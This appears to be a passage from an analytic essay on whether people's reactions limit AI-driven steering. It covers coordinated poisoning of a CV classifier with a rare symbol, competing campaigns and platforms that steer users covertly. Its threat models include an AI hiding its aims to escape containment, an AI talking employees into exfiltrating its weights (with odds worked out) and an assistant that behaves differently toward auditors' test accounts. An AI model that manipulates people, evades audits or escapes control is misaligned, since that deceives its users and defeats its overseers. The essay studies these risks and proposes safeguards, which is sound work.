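This is because such software predicts whatever is most common among CVs that look alike. The group's CVs, all of which have the symbol, make up a fraction α of the total. Ordinary users' CVs with the symbol make up another (1 − α) × ξ. In the worst case, each of these cancels out one of the group's CVs, so the plan fails for at most a fraction (1 − α) × ξ / α of the group's CVs.

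Suppose the site has a million users and 1,000 of them join the group. If about 10 ordinary CVs contain the symbol, the plan is guaranteed to succeed at least 99% of the time. With 500 such CVs, the guaranteed rate drops to 50%, and with 1,000 it drops to zero.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The symbol has to be rare among other users.
- The software has to learn well from its data. A poorly trained model is harder to influence.
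- Members need to be able to change the label (here, the listed skill) as well as the CV. If they can't, the group has to be larger.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing site, training a language model more than 2,000 times. One person acting alone could do almost nothing, but fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for near-perfect success. When members couldn't change the labels, they needed a few hundred.

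The same idea could work on a music service. In a playlist study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), changing one playlist had little effect, but a coordinated group could get a little-known artist recommended more often without much changing other users' recommendations. Organising enough people is possible in practice. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Zhang, 2024) is a two-year study of fan communities in which 43 core members mobilised millions of others to influence platforms' algorithms.

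However, these groups gain control only over how an algorithm treats one symbol or one artist, which is far less than stopping a platform from steering its users. A platform that discovered the symbol could delete it. Groups also face free-riding, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to older research on collective action. Each freelancer wants the group to succeed but would rather leave the work to others.

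### When steerers compete

Organised groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups, each wanting its own symbol to produce its own label. In some cases, a group that succeeded almost every time on its own succeeded only about a quarter of the time when the other was also active, even though neither was trying to stop the other. This is difficult to plan for because a group may not know who else is acting, but *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group can estimate its chances from partial knowledge of the others' size and strategies.

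Deliberate opponents can cancel each other's efforts, make the outcome unstable, or leave one side with a lasting advantage. Suppose two campaigns use feedback, as the city did when it adjusted its traffic charge. Campaign A wants 60% support for a new tax, and campaign B wants 40%. Every month, each campaign measures support and pushes it part of the way towards its own target.

| Share of its gap that A tries to close | Share of its gap that B tries to close | What happens to support |
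|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | Settles at 60% |
| 50% | 50% | Settles at 50% |
| 60% | 20% | Settles at 55% |
| 100% | 100% | Any swing around 50% continues forever |
| 120% | 120% | Any swing around 50% grows by 40% a month |

When the campaigns are equally strong, A pushes support up by five points every month, B pushes it down by five, and it stays at 50%. Both may be spending heavily, but someone who looked only at the polls would see no change unless one of them stopped.

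In the last two rows, either campaign would reach its target if it acted alone. Together they overcorrect, because each reacts to the latest poll without allowing for the other's next move. Better forecasts of voters wouldn't solve this unless they also predicted what the rival would do. If both campaigns use AIs that try to predict each other, they may face the same problem as Scriven's predictor and avoider, who each have to work out what the other will calculate.

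In the third row, A gets closer to its target because it pushes harder. How long this advantage lasts depends on where it comes from. If it comes from a better forecasting AI, B may be able to buy the same one next year, but if A owns the news app, B can't copy the app's reach or A's private experiments on readers.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of how large an advantage in reach can be. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among Google's top two ordinary results. If moving the site down would remove about 53% of those clicks, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. A search engine with better predictions but few users couldn't win those visitors back.

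### When the assistant belongs to the steerer

People may adapt less if they rely on an AI assistant owned by whoever is steering them. Someone who suspects that a news app favours the government might ask an assistant whether it does. If the same company owned both, the assistant could reassure them, leave out newspaper reports that criticise the app, or cast doubt on its critics.

The evidence for this argument is only indirect. The writing experiments show that a biased assistant can change people's views without their noticing, but the participants weren't using the assistant to investigate a suspicion. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a platform can weaken collective action by choosing whose behaviour its users see. If it shows everyone the people least inclined to take part, the others do less. A company could use this to discourage a boycott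 without persuading anyone that the boycott was wrong.

Outsiders would probably also catch such an assistant. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could keep sending it the same questions and look for changes. The persuasion would be much harder for individual users to notice. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. At ten conversations a week for eight weeks, that is fewer than three mentions per person, which would be easy to take for coincidence. An auditor who asked a thousand questions about jobs and money might see a clear pattern. An assistant that favoured one side on many issues would be even easier to catch.

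Crude attempts at steering are easy to notice without an audit. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and the *New York Times* soon reported it. A subtler assistant might behave differently with auditors' test accounts than with long-standing users it knew well. Auditors would then need real users to share their conversations.

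To resist steering, people also have to act on what they detect. In the basic income experiment, users who received the hidden arguments sent about as many messages as the others, but the researchers were paying them, so this is weak evidence about real customers. Switching assistants may become fairly easy, since new users in that experiment could bring a document in which their previous assistant described their preferences.

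### When adaptation protects people

People's reactions protect them from being steered to the extent that people can detect the steering or its effects, have a reason to respond, and respond faster than the steerer can learn a new method. The response must also work against the steerer, which it doesn't when people join a bandwagon or a bank run.

Speed matters in a simple model where each method of influence works until people learn to resist it, and the steerer then needs time to find another.

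| Time until people resist a method | Time to find the next one | Share of the time that steering works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13 weeks | 7% |
| 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 50% |
| 52 weeks | 1 week | 98% |

The first row applies to a trader whose rivals copy every profitable idea within a week, and the last to a platform that tests new designs every day and whose users take a year to notice how it is steering them. The platform may never have to stop steering them if it starts looking for the next method before the current one fails.

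The model assumes that the steerer never runs out of methods and that people who see through one are no warier of the next. The second assumption may be too pessimistic. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked even though it didn't tell people which arguments to expect, or even which side the chatbot was on. If one exposed attempt made people as wary as that warning did, the steerer's next method would start with about half its usual effect.

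## Which threat models of AI manipulation survive reflexivity?

A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm and how. Reflexivity greatly weakens one threat model of AI manipulation, in which a secret plan fixes a society's future decades in advance. It weakens the others much less, and two of them depend on reflexivity.

| Threat model | What the steerer must predict | Lever | Can the targets notice? | Effect of reflexivity |
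|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret long-range plan for a society | Decades of reactions and side effects | Many small hidden actions | Single actions rarely, a pattern over decades more easily | Ruins a fixed plan, but not one that its author keeps correcting |
| Trusted public forecaster | Which forecasts would come true if people believed them | The published forecast | They see the forecast, but not the alternatives | Gives the forecaster its power |
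| Platform or assistant with very many users | The next small effect | Rankings and answers | Users rarely, auditors more often | Weak until somebody exposes the steering |
| Manipulation of a few decision-makers | How particular people respond | Private advice, deception, a relationship | Sometimes, but few others are watching | Weak unless the targets warn each other |
| Unintended steering | Nothing, because training finds what works | Any output that affects the AI's score | Rarely, because the scores look good | Creates the incentive |
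| Use by a government or company | The effects of its own policies and messages | Any of the above, plus law and money | Public policies easily, private ones mainly through leaks | Strongest against visible policies |

### A secret plan for a whole society

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, two of which are social manipulation and strategic planning, which includes forecasting. In his takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and hides its aims. It might use manipulation to recruit supporters, talk a government into a policy, or persuade the people who keep it isolated to let it out.

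An AI that tried to plan a society's future in advance would need to forecast the effects of actions nobody had tried, and its early successes would change the society those forecasts described. Suppose its plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working. The whole plan then has a 12% chance of working. If the AI can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step's chance rises to 99% and the whole plan's to 82%. However, every failure also gives people a chance to discover the plan.

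Bostrom's AI is in a stronger position than Hari Seldon because it may need only a few people to do a few things, rather than a whole society to follow a plan. Once those people have acted, it can rely on its other abilities. If manipulation gave it lasting control of computers, money or weapons, people might react too late to stop it.

### A trusted public forecaster

A forecaster can choose between outcomes only if more than one forecast would come true and people believe the one it publishes. Most questions don't meet both conditions, but bank runs and some close elections may.

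If many of a bank's customers asked the same AI assistant whether their money was safe, its private answers would together work like a public forecast. ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An assistant that was too gloomy about a bank could alarm all its users on the same day, even if nobody had told it to, whereas a human adviser who made the same mistake would alarm only a few clients.

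Checking the assistant's accuracy wouldn't reveal this influence, because the bank would fail as forecast. Researchers might detect it by experimenting with different forecasts about real banks, but no responsible regulator would let them.

### Continuous steering through a platform or assistant

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described software that might influence people well before any AI could take over by itself. His examples include programs that analyse audiences for political campaigns, feeds that choose people's news, and chatbots. He worried that these tools could damage a society's ability to reason together so badly that it could no longer deal with other dangers from AI. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasive AI could be dangerous even if no AI sought power.

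Neither argument needs a long-range forecast, because the owner of a feed or an assistant can steer by feedback.

Sceptics expect modest effects. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. False stories were already cheap to produce, and their influence was limited mainly because few people wanted or saw them. They also doubted that personalising the messages would help much. The eight-week trial of hidden persuasion supports the sceptics, since users rarely raised subjects that gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them.

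Their argument about supply is strong when applied to a propagandist who can write a million articles but has to find readers for them. It is weaker when applied to the owner of a feed, who already has readers and decides what they see. Evidence that AI beats expert debaters doesn't settle the matter either, because participants had agreed to those conversations. The main disagreement is now about whether small effects on willing users would build up over years, which nobody has tested.

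### Manipulating a few decision-makers

A government's response to a crisis, or a company's decision to release an AI, may depend on a few people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. It describes people's susceptibility to influence as a weakness that could enable other dangers, such as the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from the company that built it.

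An individual official is harder to predict than a population, because quirks cancel out only across many people. An AI could compensate by talking to an official for months and adjusting its approach, or by trying several people. Suppose it needs one of 20 employees to break a rule, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. Trying all 20 gives it a 64% chance. But if half of those who refuse also report the attempt, and the first report ends the effort, its chance falls below 10%.

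Reactions can therefore protect a small group if its members talk to each other. They help less when a minister consults an assistant alone, because nobody else hears the conversation and there may be no second manipulation attempt to report. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about such cases because they measured average effects on strangers after short conversations. A minister who has relied on an assistant for years may trust it far more, or may have learned to spot its mistakes.

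### Steering that nobody intended

An AI rewarded for accuracy or engagement may learn to influence people, even if its owner doesn't want it to and it has no plan of its own. The software on the simulated news site did this. The managers of a real site might notice only that the software's predictions had improved.

People's reactions are less of an obstacle here than to a deliberate plan. If readers react to a change by becoming less predictable, training discards it and tests another. Training keeps the changes that readers happened to react to in ways that improved the score.

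This threat is limited. A service with little influence over its users can gain little by steering them, and ordinary supervised training doesn't reward steering. The software also moves people towards whatever raises its score, which may be useless to anyone with a political aim, although an owner who noticed the effect could still decide to exploit it.

### Governments, companies and the Simulmatics Corporation

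A government or company could use any of these methods deliberately. The Simulmatics Corporation, which the advertising man Edward Greenfield founded in New York in 1959, was one of the first to try to predict and steer voters with a computer. Its researchers took old opinion polls of more than 100,000 people, sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as poorer white Catholic women in eastern cities who voted Democratic, and recorded each type's views on 52 groups of issues.

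In the summer of 1960, the company advised John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign on how to handle prejudice against his Catholicism. According to its simulation, Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he could lose over his religion. An open fight over prejudice might win him support from Catholics and from others who resented it. Kennedy confronted the issue in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston that September, and he won the election.

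Two of the researchers, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson, reported the results in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). Across states outside the South, the simulation's estimates of Kennedy's vote correlated at 0.82 with the actual results, although they relied on polls from 1958 or earlier. This was a good forecast of which states would favour Kennedy most, but it doesn't show that the advice won him any votes. Other people had given him the same advice, and nobody could rerun the election without it. Kennedy won the national vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so even a tiny effect could have mattered, as could almost anything else in the campaign.

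The company didn't turn this early success into lasting power. *If Then* (2020), by the historian Jill Lepore, describes how it did research for the American military in Vietnam and went bankrupt in 1970.

Half a century later, the British company Cambridge Analytica offered campaigns a similar service based on profiles of voters' personalities. *Psychological Operations in Digital Political Campaigns* (Bakir, 2020) examines whether this was psychological warfare. There is little evidence that the service was unusually effective. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology.

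Both companies could only advise. Unlike the owner of a popular app, they had no large audience of their own and couldn't run thousands of experiments on voters and correct their methods every day.

A government can also weaken the reactions that would otherwise limit it. It could block rival assistants, prosecute auditors or pressure newspapers not to report what they find. Citizens might then suspect the government of steering them but have no effective way to respond. Reflexivity protects people much better in a country where courts, journalists and opposition parties can act on what they discover.

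### What developers and regulators test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, includes an exploratory warning level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations while interacting with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The framework argues against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable if people notice the manipulation, but steering through a platform is hard to resist because it is slow and unnoticed.

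*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies the company ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told AI models to manipulate participants' beliefs and behaviour on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. They compared the results with those of people who had no conversation with an AI, and also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, and the AI was least effective on health. King notes that results from this controlled setting may not predict behaviour outside it.

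Tests like these measure how conversations affect individuals, and they can miss small effects that would matter across a population. Suppose a hidden change to an assistant raises support for a policy from 50% to 51%. If researchers asked everyone only once, they would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. With 10,000 people in total, the chance would be about 17%. Asking the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but a one-point shift would still be hard to detect.

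The framework also concentrates on misuse by outsiders. Google DeepMind requires adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the manipulation level, but not before it uses the model internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. Those measures wouldn't stop a company's leaders from using the model to plan how the company influences the public. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment and for its limited external accountability.

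OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer has a category for persuasion. OpenAI removed it after recent models had reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A risk now has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely:

- There must be a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- The company must be able to measure the relevant ability.
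- The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021.
- The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. Gradual steering does fit the criteria poorly, because it may kill nobody and do no measurable financial damage. But a government that used it to stay in power could do harm that is very hard to undo. The framework still covers part of the threat to decision-makers, because one of its research categories, long-range autonomy, includes a model's ability to trick people into helping it carry out an attack.

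Outside the framework, OpenAI restricts using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. These measures mainly constrain customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began revising the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical level of hacking ability and another model broke into an outside company's systems.

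The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering whole populations. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies that follow the code must always consider. The definition covers "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", including by influence that people can't reasonably detect. The chapter also lists forecasting ability and the number of users as possible sources of risk.

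The code requires evaluations by qualified outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. It doesn't set a specific test for effects on a population. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where officials discussed how data on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. Such data could show whether a model's influence grows with the number of people who rely on it.

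The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift in research from mass-produced misleading content to subtler influence, such as flattery and emotional exploitation. It calls for studies under realistic conditions and for studies of AI systems that distribute content, including social media platforms. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the report found measurable effects in experiments but little evidence of manipulation at scale. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few researchers have been able to look for manipulation at scale.

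### Safeguards and their costs

A government could separate the people and software that make forecasts from those that act on them. For example, a statistics office with no say over policy could publish AI forecasts on a fixed schedule, answering questions that others chose. The office would then have less opportunity to pick forecasts to suit the government, and its AI would have fewer ways to influence events.

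The objection to separating forecasts from actions is that useful advice has to connect them. A health minister wants to know what each possible vaccination campaign would achieve, and whoever answers will influence the choice. A dishonest owner could also secretly reconnect the two. Separation would help most against a powerful public forecaster and against accidental steering. It would do little about a platform that steers by trial and error, because such a platform hardly needs forecasts.

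Outside measurement of steering ability is more promising for platforms. The browser-extension experiments on search results showed that researchers can measure some of a company's influence without its cooperation. A regulator could go further and require large platforms to keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older version for a year, so that outsiders could compare them with other users. If reactions spread between users, the regulator could assign whole towns instead of individuals.

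Companies have already begun to give outsiders more access for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four organisations work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Similar teams could check a company's instructions to its assistant and its experiments on users.

There are several objections to such measurement:

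- It could expose private conversations, so researchers would need strict limits on what they could see and keep.
- The results could show other companies which methods work best.
- Researchers can't ethically test harmful manipulation on real voters, and tests with harmless goals may underestimate or overestimate it.
- A large effect isn't necessarily harmful. A navigation app that moves thousands of drivers off a flooded road has great steering ability and is using it well.

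A regulator would therefore have to judge the purpose of the influence as well as its size. But it could measure the size to decide which few companies to examine closely.

Several independent sources of forecasts would make it harder for any one forecaster to choose an outcome, and would also catch more honest mistakes. If three independent forecasters each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if all three use the same AI model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority could be wrong 20% of the time. A newspaper that compared three such services might take their agreement as strong evidence when it had in effect consulted one source.

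More forecasts can also do harm. During a bank run, a trusted regulator may be able to restore calm because people don't hear a dozen competing predictions. A country could give one body the job of speaking in an emergency and let others check its record afterwards, but that body's power would then be greatest during emergencies.

Key decision-makers need different protection. An AI company could require two people to approve any transfer of its model's weights, and ask employees to report every attempt to talk them out of the rules. In the example with 20 employees, requiring two named people to agree independently would cut the AI's chance of success from 64% to 0.25%. The two approvers would have to avoid relying on the same AI assistant, since it could mislead both. Such rules slow urgent decisions, and the leaders who would be most useful for an AI to influence can often exempt themselves.

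Governments could also limit a steerer's reach by making it easy for users to switch assistants and take their data with them. Dissatisfied users could then leave, and each company would have fewer people to steer. But ten smaller assistants are harder to audit than one large one, and some might compete by telling users what they want to hear. Easy switching also doesn't help users who are happy with an assistant because they haven't noticed its influence, so it works best together with outside measurement.
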